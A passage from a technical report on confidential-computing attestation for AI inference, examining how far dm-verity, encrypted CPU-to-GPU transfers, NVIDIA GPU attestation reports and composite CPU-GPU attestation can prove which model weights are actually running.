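In this argument, the hardware identifies the code, but somebody still has to read that code to know that it checks the configuration file and doesn't switch off dm-verity's error handling. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, reasons the same way about an open-source inference server with secret weights. The server computes a digest of the weights it loads and adds it to the attestation evidence, and a verifier trusts the digest because they trust the measured server code. Imamura sketches this case but did not build it.

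Tinfoil fixes the expected hash before the VM starts, so a mismatch stops the load. In Imamura's version, the VM would load whatever weights it found and report their digest, and the verifier would have to reject a wrong one. This is more flexible because one VM image can serve any model without a new launch measurement, but the server has to hash the same bytes that it loads. If it hashed the file and then opened it again to load it, as Intel Labs' printed loader does, a correctly attested server could report a digest that doesn't match the weights it loaded.

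When the weights are private, users can't complete the last step of the client's argument. They can see that the root hash is the same as yesterday, but they can't rebuild it or know what it stands for. Imamura, citing work from 2004, describes a digest as an identifier that doesn't guarantee how the thing it identifies behaves. One remedy in the paper is to run a benchmark on the secret weights inside a confidential VM and attest the score together with the digest.

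In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a reference design for model providers, the weights stay encrypted outside the VM, and the VM gets the keys only if its measurements are approved. This keeps the weights secret from the host but doesn't necessarily show that they are the right ones, because some disk encryption has no integrity check. With the cipher that Tinfoil uses for private models, altered data decrypts to garbage without an error, so Tinfoil keeps the hash tree underneath the encryption.

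### Where the check stops

dm-verity checks a block as it comes off the disk. After that the block sits in the page cache or in the loader's own memory, and nothing verifies it again unless the kernel has to reread it. The host can't reach either copy, but the VM's kernel can, and so can an attacker who takes over the kernel.

The loader may also change the values it reads. The root hash, like a file digest, stays the same if an extra option in the start-up command makes vLLM quantize the weights. Undisclosed quantization is one of the problems that Tinfoil set out to solve. The start-up command is in the attested configuration file, so adding the option would change the launch measurement. Anyone who read the file would see the option, but a customer who compared only root hashes would miss it.

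Weights can also arrive without passing through the verified volume. The vLLM bug described earlier let the engine fetch some weights from an unpinned revision, and dm-verity would not have checked those weights even if it was working correctly. An engine can also replace its weights after start-up. Tinfoil's example gives the container writable directories in memory, so software inside it could store a downloaded file there. Whether it does depends on the code in the container.

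Finally, dm-verity can't check GPU memory. Tinfoil's boot process checks each GPU's attestation and aborts if the check fails. The check establishes that the GPU is running in confidential mode, but it doesn't compare the weights in GPU memory with anything.

### Does this prove "exactly what model is running"?

The title of Tinfoil's post says that it does. Elsewhere the post claims only that the system "cannot read bytes that don't match the committed hash". Even this is true only of the weight volume, since the container may be able to read or download other files.

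Tinfoil's best reply is that it attests more than the weight volume. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the boot program, the vLLM container and the start-up command, either directly or through the configuration file. The security-critical parts are open source, and outsiders can rebuild the VM image byte for byte. The weights in GPU memory are whatever this known software produces from the verified bytes. If the software loads the volume faithfully and has no other source of weights, the right model is running.

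This argument seems to me decisive against the most likely cheat, a host that puts a cheaper model on the disk. It is weaker against software faults, because attesting code doesn't make it correct. A container with the vLLM bug would have had a valid digest. vLLM also depends on a lot of other code, and few customers will read any of it. If an attacker exploits a bug in the serving software after start-up, the launch measurement stays the same.

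The argument also relies on the processor's signing key staying secret. Imamura points to TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys by tapping the connection to a server's memory, with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars. An attacker with the key can forge a report with any launch measurement, so the argument fails at step 1. Imamura recommends hosting on machines run by a neutral party, since the worst case is someone with both a motive to cheat and physical access. An inference provider with its own hardware is in that position.

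Customers of Tinfoil's shared service connect to a router in its own confidential VM, and the router verifies the VMs that run the models. The router's code fixes the public repository for each model but accepts that repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights, which the router would accept, and the router's own measurement wouldn't change. The new release would be on the public record, but a client that verified only the router wouldn't notice it. The router publishes the release and expected measurement for each model it serves. To know which weights are behind an answer, a customer also has to look up that release and compare its root hash with one they have computed themselves or trust.

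## Sending weights into a confidential GPU

dm-verity stops checking once the weights are in the VM's own memory. The NVIDIA driver then sends them to the GPU in encrypted form, through the staging buffer. This keeps the host from altering the weights in transit, but the GPU can't tell whether the driver sent the right weights.

### Why the GPU can't read the VM's memory

Programs usually move data to a GPU by direct memory access (DMA). The program gives the GPU an address in main memory, and the GPU reads the data itself. In a confidential VM, the GPU can't read private memory this way. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that the host never has and, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, lets devices reach only the pages that the VM has marked as shared.

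The restriction makes sense because the host decides which devices to attach to the VM. A fake or compromised device with free access could read customers' prompts, or overwrite weights in the page cache after dm-verity had checked them. The same restriction applies to disks and network cards, but those only store or forward data, so the VM can encrypt it first without sharing the key. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs the key too.

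### The path of one chunk

Suppose vLLM has read a tensor from a verified volume and asks CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to copy it to the GPU. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's documents and outside research together suggest these steps:

1. The CUDA driver, which runs inside the VM, takes a chunk of the tensor from private memory and encrypts it with AES-GCM. This standard cipher also produces an authentication tag, a short value computed from the key and the encrypted data.
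2. The driver writes the encrypted chunk and its tag to the staging buffer in shared memory.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory, fetches both over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU.
4. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, decryption fails and the driver gets an error.
5. If they match, the copy engine writes the plaintext to protected GPU memory, and the model can use it.

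The chunks are probably about half a megabyte each. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the decryption calls inside a VM while the GPU sent it 8.25 GiB. They counted 17,505 calls of about 517 KB, which matches the size of the staging buffers. If loading uses chunks of the same size, a 140 GB model is sent to the GPU in about 270,000 chunks, each with its own tag.

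According to Gu and colleagues, once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed protected memory, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. The host therefore can't make the model's computation read weights straight from the staging buffer.

Nertney and Mandakolathur call the AES-GCM tag a digital signature, which could mislead an auditor. Only one party can make a real signature, but with AES-GCM both ends hold the same key, so either could have made the tag. The GPU can rely on the tag to check what it receives, but a third party can't use it as evidence.

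### Keys and counters

The driver and the GPU agree on keys when the driver starts, using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. The driver exchanges messages with the GPU's system processor, a small controller on the chip. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends a value derived from its own random secret, then combines the value it receives with that secret. Both sides get the same master secret, which a host that records every message can't compute.

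A host could still sit between the VM and the GPU and run a separate exchange with each. To rule this out, the VM has to confirm that a genuine GPU is at the other end. It can do this by checking the chain of certificates that links a key fused into the chip to NVIDIA.

The driver and the GPU then derive the working keys from the master secret. An H100 has 44 of them, according to a list compiled by Gu and colleagues. The eight logical copy engines have four keys each, 32 in total. Each engine uses different keys for kernel drivers and for ordinary programs such as vLLM, and different keys for data entering and leaving the GPU. Separate keys for each direction prevent the host from feeding data that the GPU sent out back in as if the VM had sent it, because the tag on that data fails verification.

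The VM and the GPU use counters to block replayed data. AES-GCM needs a 96-bit initialization vector that must never repeat under the same key, so each side keeps a running count for every channel and direction and advances it after each chunk. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any number that arrives with the data. If the host resends an old chunk, the GPU uses a later count to check it, and authentication fails. Authentication also fails if the host swaps two chunks or removes one, because a chunk then arrives at a count it wasn't encrypted for.

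A long-running server can use up its counter. The driver should then change the key, but according to the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), key rotation did not yet work on Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100's Hopper, or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that mode, transfers fail when the counter runs out, and the operator has to restart the VM to get new keys. The failure is inconvenient but safe, and loading even a very large model uses only a tiny part of the counter's range.

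### What the IBM and Ohio State study found

Gu and colleagues investigated how much of this protection exists in practice. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so the team added logging to them. The CUDA driver's source is not public, so they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with a modified version that recorded the calls. They also dumped shared memory from the hypervisor to see what a hostile host would see, and compared their results with NVIDIA's patents to work out what each part of the GPU does.

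They identified six paths between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the system processor | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies | It can read message headers and queue positions, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Transfers through the system processor | Small pieces of driver data, from 8 to 4,096 bytes | It can tell large transfers from small ones by their timing |
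| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | It can see when a new report arrives |
| Unified memory | Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU memory | It can change some queue pointers, but the GPU checks signatures on the commands |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that erase freed GPU memory | It can read the commands and tamper with the completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, GPU programs and the commands that run them | Unknown |

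The command path leaks the most. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping in plaintext. The table of addresses for these structures begins with its own address, so the host can easily find it by checking memory page by page. By changing the read and write positions in the queue, the host might then get the GPU to repeat or skip a command. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but they don't show an attack that changes data in GPU memory.

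The weights take the CUDA path, which the team couldn't fully trace. They saw the CUDA driver collect two sets of keys from the kernel driver, one for the copy engines and one for a separate security processor. They inferred from the keys, and from what would need protection, that the driver encrypts weights with a copy-engine key and stages them as described above. They call this "reasoned speculation" and mark the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

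Asad and Grunseid's trace somewhat supports the inference, because the VM decrypted about as much data as the GPU had sent. But the trace covers transfers from the GPU to the VM, and loading goes the other way. Asad and Grunseid were also measuring speed and took the security as given. A more direct test would flip a bit in the staging buffer during a load and check whether the copy fails, but neither paper reports trying this. For weights, the claim that the GPU rejects altered data therefore depends mainly on NVIDIA's own description.

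The study also tested only one H100 at a time. The server had eight, but its confidential mode did not support more than one per VM. The study used driver versions 550 and 570, while the Blackwell benchmarks of 2026 used version 595. The results may not carry over to newer hardware or to models spread across several GPUs.

With several GPUs, the weights may also travel over NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the traffic on NVLink. If each GPU loads its share of the model from the VM, the weights don't cross NVLink. If one GPU loads them and passes them on, they cross it in plaintext, and someone able to tap the link could read or change them. Blackwell servers can encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA says in its 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You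 Down* that the B200 and B300 support this for up to eight GPUs.

### What a valid tag proves

If the path works as NVIDIA describes, a valid tag shows that the GPU received the bytes the VM's driver sent, but not that those bytes matched the signed file. The driver encrypts whatever it finds at the address the loader gives it, so the tag is still valid if the loader opened the wrong file, quantized the weights, or read a page that another program had edited. The copy engine has no reference value to compare against, and the GPU's attestation report doesn't supply one, since its measurement records cover firmware and configuration.

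The tag protects the contents of a chunk, but a separate copy command sets its destination in GPU memory. If the correct bytes went to the wrong address, the model would still have wrong weights. A correct load therefore also requires protection for the CUDA command queues, and Gu and colleagues could also only infer that this protection exists.

A hostile host can still do harm without changing any weights. It can delay the transfer, drop or corrupt chunks until the load fails, or reset the GPU, which destroys the keys and wipes the protected memory. Confidential mode doesn't promise to prevent any of this. The host can also estimate the model's size from the volume of traffic. A model that takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight takes about 35 GB at 4 bits, so the host could probably tell if the loader had quantized it before the copy.

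The host can also reach the GPU through its control registers. Outside confidential mode, an administrator on the host can change these registers and the GPU's memory directly. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks access to protected memory and hides nearly all the registers. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space of an H100 and got nonzero values from 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, compared with 7.94% outside confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document what the registers that are still visible do, and the team asked it to. Their scan only read the registers and didn't test what a host could do by writing to them.

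These protections don't stop software inside the VM from changing the weights before the driver encrypts them. A program that has taken over the serving process can also copy different values to the same GPU addresses later, with valid tags. Tampering before encryption might take little effort. Gu and colleagues used a modified OpenSSL library to observe the CUDA driver's encryption calls, and a library in that position could also alter the plaintext before encrypting it. The GPU would accept the result. Tinfoil's attested container makes this attack harder, but not for an attacker who breaks into the serving software once it is running.

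### How much longer loading takes

The CPU does the encryption, which limits the transfer speed. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published measurements from a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. Large copies from the VM to one GPU ran at about 10 GB per second in confidential mode. Four threads were no faster than one, and sixteen cut the speed to 5.4 GB per second, because the driver encrypts on only about one core at a time for each GPU.

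Elsewhere, the same paper reports copy speeds to the GPU of 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. It doesn't explain why the confidential speed is lower here than the 10 GB per second it also reports. Data collection spanned several weeks and several software versions, which might explain the difference. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer in its operations guide because that version encrypts faster on processors with AVX-512 instructions, with the largest gains in setups that use staging buffers. For the 140 GB model, the copy alone would take about 3 seconds without confidential mode, 14 seconds at the faster confidential speed and 40 seconds at the slower one.

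Even the slower copy takes less time than hashing the same model on one CPU core, and far less than loading it from slow network storage. On a server with fast local drives and verification spread over many cores, the encrypted copy could become the slowest step. Splitting the model across GPUs then helps, since each GPU has its own encrypted session and CPU core.

Confidential mode also removes some fast loading methods. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with GPU memory. Loading straight from a drive into protected GPU memory, as fastsafetensors does with GPUDirect Storage, probably fails for the same reason. This slightly helps anyone who wants to verify the weights, because every byte has to pass through the VM's memory, where the CPU can hash it before the driver encrypts it.

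The slowdown from confidential mode matters most when a server keeps changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a VM with one H100 that swapped between three models of 16 to 27 GB. Loading took significantly longer in confidential mode, while unloading took at most a hundredth of a second in either mode. Over 20-minute runs, throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode. The server finished 50% of requests within a 40-second limit in confidential mode and 70% without it.

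Confidential mode slows a server much less if the server loads one model and keeps it, because the weights stay in GPU memory and only small amounts of data move between the CPU and GPU afterward. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4–8% on H100s. NVIDIA's 2026 test of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs found losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid got 1–3% on B200s with well-configured software, but 30–40% with serving software that hadn't been adapted to confidential mode. The larger loss comes from how that software waits for each output token to return from the GPU, not from loading weights.

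### Direct access to the VM's memory

TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is a standard for extending a confidential VM's protection to a device such as a GPU, so that transfers between them no longer need a staging buffer. The processor has to support it, through TDX Connect on Intel's chips and SEV-TIO on AMD's. A trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the GPU over SPDM, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the device, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly. The hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link and protects it against tampering.

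This removes the software encryption and the limit of one core per GPU. It should also close some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because the driver would no longer have to decide piece by piece what to protect in shared memory.

According to the most recent of these sources, TDISP wasn't ready for general use. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025 as a future alternative for the B100 and B200. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver 590 still supported only staging buffers, and that Linux first supported encrypted PCIe links in version 6.19, in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on the B200 system they tested.

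Even when TDISP arrives, it won't verify which weights the GPU has. The GPU will receive an exact copy of what is in the VM's private memory, whether that is the published model, a quantized one or one that a program inside the VM has altered. Weights could also still change inside the VM after they are checked and before they are used.

TDISP could make matters slightly worse in two ways. With staging buffers, the driver handles every byte on the CPU and could hash exactly what it encrypts, but with direct access the GPU fetches the data itself, so hashing on the CPU has to be a separate pass. The VM must also trust the GPU with more. Faulty or malicious GPU firmware currently can't access the VM's private memory, which includes the page cache holding the verified weights, but an accepted TDISP device can.

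### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

Once the weights arrive, the firewall keeps the host out of protected GPU memory. Secondary sources disagree about whether the memory chips themselves hold ciphertext. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, which seems to conflict with the need for plaintext noted by Gu and colleagues. A GPU could in principle fit both descriptions by decrypting data as it reads it from the memory chips, which is how a confidential VM's main memory works.

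The H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA relies on the packaging to keep probes out. To probe the memory, an attacker would have to open the package without destroying the chip.

The clearest statement that a GPU encrypts its memory is in the August 2025 release notes, where NVIDIA says that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts transactions between the GPU and its external memory chips. The notes also cover Hopper GPUs and the B200 but contain no such statement about them. The difference makes sense, because memory chips outside the package have exposed connections that an attacker could tap.

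NVIDIA is less specific about its newest hardware. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, it writes that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack "protects" the memory of its 72 GPUs, which could mean either encryption or a firewall like the H100's. The 2026 post on the B200 and B300 mentions encryption on NVLink but not in memory. A security assessment should therefore assume that the high-bandwidth memory on these GPUs is unencrypted until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

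Memory encryption on the RTX PRO 6000 makes little difference to someone checking weights. It protects against a person with a probe on the memory connections, but programs on the GPU read and write the memory as if it weren't encrypted. Software that can overwrite the weights in GPU memory can therefore do so just as easily as it could without encryption.

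## Reading a GPU attestation report

Nobody outside a confidential VM can read the GPU's protected memory to see which weights it holds. The evidence an outsider can get is an attestation report, which the GPU signs with its own key. The report is hard to forge and describes the GPU in detail, but it contains no information about the weights.

### How a verifier checks the report

Gu and colleagues reconstructed most of the procedure for an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's attestation tools and kernel driver. The verifying program can run inside the VM or at a remote service. It takes these steps:

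1. It generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and requests a report containing that number. This stops an operator from replaying an old report.
2. It collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the kernel driver. They form a chain from NVIDIA's root certificate, through intermediate ones, to the individual chip and then to the key that signs reports.
3. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false chain. It then checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
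4. It checks the report's signature against the last certificate and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
5. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS from the report. The VBIOS is firmware in flash memory on the GPU board.
6. It downloads a *reference integrity manifest* for each of the two versions from NVIDIA. A manifest is a signed file listing the measurements that NVIDIA accepts for that version. The verifier checks the manifest's signature and certificates too.
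7. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the values in the manifests. If any of them don't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

If everything matches, software in the VM can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work. The security firm CENSUS tested H100s in confidential VMs on Google's cloud in 2025. According to its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the VM had to make this switch after every reboot, and the attestation report didn't show the GPU's ready state. A customer therefore can't tell from the GPU's report whether the software in the VM waited for the verification to succeed before making the switch.

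The GPU hashes its firmware into the measurement records. It also combines certain firmware measurements with a secret fused into the chip to derive the key that signs the report. The weights affect neither the records nor the key.

### What the 64 records measure

Each record contains a hash of one measured component, a size, and a code for the type of measurement. The manifests label the records only by number, and developers have asked NVIDIA which component each number stands for. One manifest is for the VBIOS and the other for the "driver", a name that can mislead readers into thinking the manifest contains hashes of the driver's code.

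In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module and finding that the measurements still matched the manifest. A reply explained that some of the GPU's firmware is in flash memory and the kernel driver loads the rest when it starts. The GPU measures both, along with its fuses, which are one-time switches that fix a chip's settings. The "driver" manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads. According to the reply, NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

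This matters for weights because a malicious driver could leak the session keys or help other software send the wrong weights, while the GPU, running genuine firmware, kept producing valid reports. The developer concluded that the VM's own attestation has to cover the driver, for instance by protecting the VM's root file system with dm-verity. CENSUS reached the same conclusion. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends turning on Secure Boot, so that the VM loads only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed.

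NVIDIA doesn't document every record, but the way it distributes reference values shows that no record depends on the weights. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* describes the public service that supplies the manifests. Each manifest's identifier names a chip and a driver version, as in `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` (GH100 is the H100's chip), and everyone using that combination gets the same manifest. NVIDIA can't know which models its customers will load, so if a record depended on the weights, almost no machine would match its manifest. In practice, GPUs pass with all sorts of models loaded.

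This argument covers only the records that a manifest lists. A record with no reference value could in principle contain anything, but nothing in NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the GPU uses such a record for weights.

### When a hardware repair changes the report

The measurements do change with some properties of GPU memory. Some H100-generation GPUs develop a faulty memory channel, one of the paths between the processor and its memory chips. During diagnostics, NVIDIA can permanently disable the channel by programming fuses, and the GPU then works normally.

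The repair changes the measurements because disabling a channel alters the GPU's configuration. In an advisory, NVIDIA warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so a healthy repaired GPU fails attestation with a measurement mismatch. The report doesn't cover the memory's contents, so replacing every weight in the remaining channels wouldn't change it.

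NVIDIA advises customers to upgrade the driver and suggests that, until then, they refer their security teams to the advisory to explain the failures. Upgrading is much better, because the advisory can't show whether a particular mismatch came from a repair or from tampered firmware. After the upgrade, a repaired GPU should pass, so any remaining mismatch needs investigating.

Google Cloud lists another false alarm, in which attestation fails with a mismatch in record 9. The workaround is to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM doesn't help. Operators who see enough failures like these may start overriding them and could then miss a real one.

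### What NVIDIA's claims cover

Most customers never look at the 64 records. They receive a token, which is a signed summary of the verification from NVIDIA's remote attestation service or another verifier. The token's fields are called claims. Version 3.0, the newest set in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, became available through the remote service in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. It splits some of version 2.0's bundled checks into separate claims.

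A version 3.0 token has six claims about the verification as a whole, including the nonce and a single overall result. It can also have up to 31 claims for each GPU, which fall into these groups:

| Group | Claims | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 6 | GPU model, the chip's unique ID, firmware manufacturer, architecture, token issuer, links to switches |
| Report certificates, signature and nonce | 7 | Whether the report is authentic and fresh |
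| Reference manifests | 13 | Whether the verifier obtained and authenticated both manifests, and whether they fit the installed versions |
| Versions | 2 | Driver and VBIOS version numbers |
| Measurements | 1 | Whether the records match the manifests |
| Debug and secure boot | 2 | Whether debugging is disabled and secure boot is enabled |

None of these claims names a model, file, container, process or tensor.

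The claim most likely to cause confusion is `measres`, the result of the comparison in step 7. NVIDIA defines it as whether the "runtime measurements" in the manifests match those in the report. Someone who sees "runtime measurements: success" on a dashboard could easily think the verifier checked the running model. NVIDIA's older version 1.0 claims are clearer. One of them lists any mismatched records with their "runtime" value, which the GPU reported when asked, and their "golden" value, which comes from NVIDIA's manifest. Both are measurements of firmware and configuration.

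The token's version 3.0 claims include only the result of the comparison, not the measured values. A customer who wants to examine the values needs the raw report.

The nonce is the one value in the report that the requester chooses freely. A program could set it to the hash of a weight file, and the GPU would sign a report containing that hash. The signature would show that somebody had sent the GPU that hash, but not that the matching weights were in GPU memory, because the GPU doesn't compare the nonce with anything.

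In another forum thread, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user asked whether the report could identify the process, container or model running on the GPU at a given time. According to NVIDIA's claims list, it can't. NVIDIA also describes its attestation services only in terms of the hardware, as proof that a GPU is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware".

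### Blackwell, Rubin and the next token format

Newer GPUs haven't changed this. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the structure and content of the claims as identical to Hopper's. The documentation is out of date in places, however. According to it, the architecture claim is true only for Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but the claim is also true in a sample Blackwell token that Intel (2026) published. An auditor should therefore check a token from the actual hardware as well as the documentation.

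NVIDIA's public descriptions of Vera Rubin focus on covering more devices. The product page describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. In the abstract for a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, describe the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Neither source mentions measuring the weights or any other part of the workload.

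Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are also drafting a new common token format for CPU and GPU results, which Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) set out in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. It would help with the unnamed records because it identifies components in words. The sample Blackwell entries all describe the GPU itself, including its security processor, hardware configuration, fuses and firmware.

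The format also has a field for the purpose of the verification. In the sample, its value is `CC-Bounce-Buffer`, which probably means that the GPU receives its data through staging buffers. An auditor could learn from this how the weights reached the GPU, but not which weights they were.

The format puts each measured component into one of three lists, depending on whether it matched its reference value, did not match it, or had no reference value. In the sample token, the fuses and some of the firmware have no reference values, yet the GPU gets the status "affirming". The token is an illustration and may not reflect how NVIDIA's verifier will behave. If a real token looked like this, the customer should ask why nobody had checked those components.

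### Two machines with different weights

Suppose two servers each run a confidential VM on an Intel processor with one Blackwell GPU. Both use the same VM image, driver and GPU firmware, and neither GPU has had a memory repair. Machine A loads a published 140 GB model. Machine B loads a copy that someone has fine-tuned to behave differently, with the same file names and the same size. The files are on ordinary disks, and nothing in either VM measures them. A verifier asks both machines for evidence:

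| Evidence | A and B | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU: 64 measurement records | Same | GPU firmware, fuses and configuration |
| GPU: driver and VBIOS versions | Same | Installed versions |
| GPU: comparison, secure boot and debug claims | Same | Firmware and settings |
| GPU: chip ID, chip certificates, signature | Different | The individual chip |
| CPU: launch measurement | Same | The VM's firmware |
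| CPU: runtime registers 0 to 2 | Same | The VM's boot chain |
| CPU: runtime register 3 | Same, all zeros | Whatever software in the VM adds to it |
| CPU: report data | Different | A value the VM chooses, such as the hash of its encryption key |

Some of the evidence differs between the two machines, but it would differ even if both ran the same model. If the operator swapped the models, the chip IDs and certificates would stay with their machines, so a verifier who had recorded all the evidence beforehand would not notice the swap.

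According to Google Cloud, users can extend register 3 with measurements of their own software. The verifier shouldn't expect it to contain anything by default. In Intel's sample token, which combines evidence from a CPU and its GPUs, register 3 is all zeros.

The operator can make the CPU evidence depend on the weights in two ways. One is to attest the root hash of a verified weight volume, as Tinfoil does. Machines A and B would then have different root hashes and, on an Intel processor, different values in the register that covers the kernel command line.

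The other way is for software in the VM to hash the weights while loading them and add the digest to register 3. The processor doesn't store the digest directly. It computes

new register 3 = SHA-384(old register 3 ‖ digest)

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The register is 48 bytes long and starts as zeros. A verifier who has the right digest can therefore do the same calculation and compare the results. If the software has also added other measurements, the verifier needs a log of all of them in order. Machine A would match the expected value and machine B wouldn't. In both designs, the GPU's measurement records and claims stay the same on the two machines.

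The processor doesn't check that the digest matches the model being loaded. A malicious loader could load the fine-tuned model on machine B but add the digest of the published one, and register 3 would still hold the expected value. As with Imamura's proposed server, the digest can be trusted only if the code that reports it can be trusted, so the verifier has to check the launch measurement and the other registers first.

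### Composite attestation

In composite attestation, a verifier checks evidence from the CPU and the GPU together. With Intel's service, software in the VM collects a report from each. Intel verifies the CPU's report and sends the GPU's to NVIDIA, then returns one signed token containing both results. Intel prefers this to checking the GPU alone because a GPU is not a complete confidential computing environment and relies on the VM to manage the data it receives. A request can cover up to eight GPUs.

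The CPU evidence identifies the code that loads the weights, and the GPU evidence shows that the chip at the other end is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware. A verifier who trusts both, and has checked an attested weight digest, can infer that the expected weights reached the GPU. Neither report measures them in GPU memory. (Researchers have designed accelerators that do measure the workload, but NVIDIA's GPUs don't.)

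Combining the two reports doesn't fill this gap if the CPU evidence has no weight digest. Machine B's composite token in the first set-up would pass every check that machine A's passed. Intel's example rules for accepting a GPU cover the overall result, secure boot, the versions and the manifests, and both machines would satisfy them. Intel presents most of these rules as fragments to combine into a fuller policy. To cover weights, that policy needs a rule that compares the CPU's measurements with reference values.

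The claim named `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` covers only the GPUs. In Intel's sample, it is true even though the CPU section lists the processor's security updates as "OutOfDate". CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements and other embedded values themselves instead of relying on a service's verdict.

### Checking that the reports belong together

A genuine CPU report and a genuine GPU report can come from different machines. The nonce shows that a GPU report is recent but not which VM uses the GPU. A dishonest operator could pair the report of an attested VM with one from a GPU elsewhere in the data center. The weights might then be on unprotected hardware.

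Intel's composite service wasn't working on Google's cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so the team linked the two reports itself:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server in the VM. The server generates a key and a certificate, and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the CPU report.
2. The client checks the CPU report and its measurements, then confirms that the certificate is the one in the report.
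3. The client opens an encrypted connection to the server, which must use that certificate. The server obtains a GPU report and sends back NVIDIA's token over this connection.

The client now knows that the GPU token came from the attested VM, but it still relies on the VM's software to query the GPU that the model uses. In this design the server also generates the nonce for the GPU report, so the client has to trust the server that the report is fresh. If the client supplied its own nonce, it could check freshness itself.

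This works only if the client has verified the server's code. Otherwise, a server on any confidential VM could fetch a GPU token from another machine and pass it to the client over its own authenticated connection.

Kostal and colleagues' draft includes an optional field that indicates whether the components are "provably bound to each other", with the values true, false and unknown. The draft assumes that the VM's hardware stays the same after setup, since the token reflects the system only at the moment of collection. Adding a GPU later requires a new attestation. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. When a large model is split across several GPUs, they normally do share such data over these links, so this setup seems to fall outside the draft's trust model.

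Nertney and Gilson say that one challenge NVIDIA has encountered is binding separate devices together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), another draft, proposes that one trusted component sign a single token containing its own measurements and a digest of each device's evidence. An untrusted intermediary could then carry the evidence but couldn't swap one device's report for another's. Each device's evidence would go into the bundle unchanged, so the GPU's evidence would still not include a measurement of the weights.

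## Hashing the weights in GPU memory

A GPU's attestation report doesn't include the weights, but a program running on the GPU can read them and compute a *tensor digest*, a hash of the weight tensors in memory rather than of the file. If the digest matches a trusted reference value, the right values were in GPU memory when the program read them. The check therefore detects earlier corruption, such as a disk returning altered bytes on the second read or a copy going to the wrong address, but it doesn't detect later changes. For example, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the digest for every answer.

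The Sentry system (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes whole models this way. Gan and Ghodsi assume that an attacker can tamper with a model at any point before it reaches GPU memory, whether on the site that distributes it, in transit, or on the user's own storage, and that the machine running the check is honest.

### From blocks to one digest

Like Spoczynski and Melara, Gan and Ghodsi use a Merkle tree so that the GPU can hash many blocks at once. Sentry works in four steps:

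1. The loader puts the model into GPU memory as usual.
2. A GPU program divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to one thread, which hashes it.
3. A second program joins neighboring digests in pairs and hashes each pair into one new digest. It repeats this until only the root remains.
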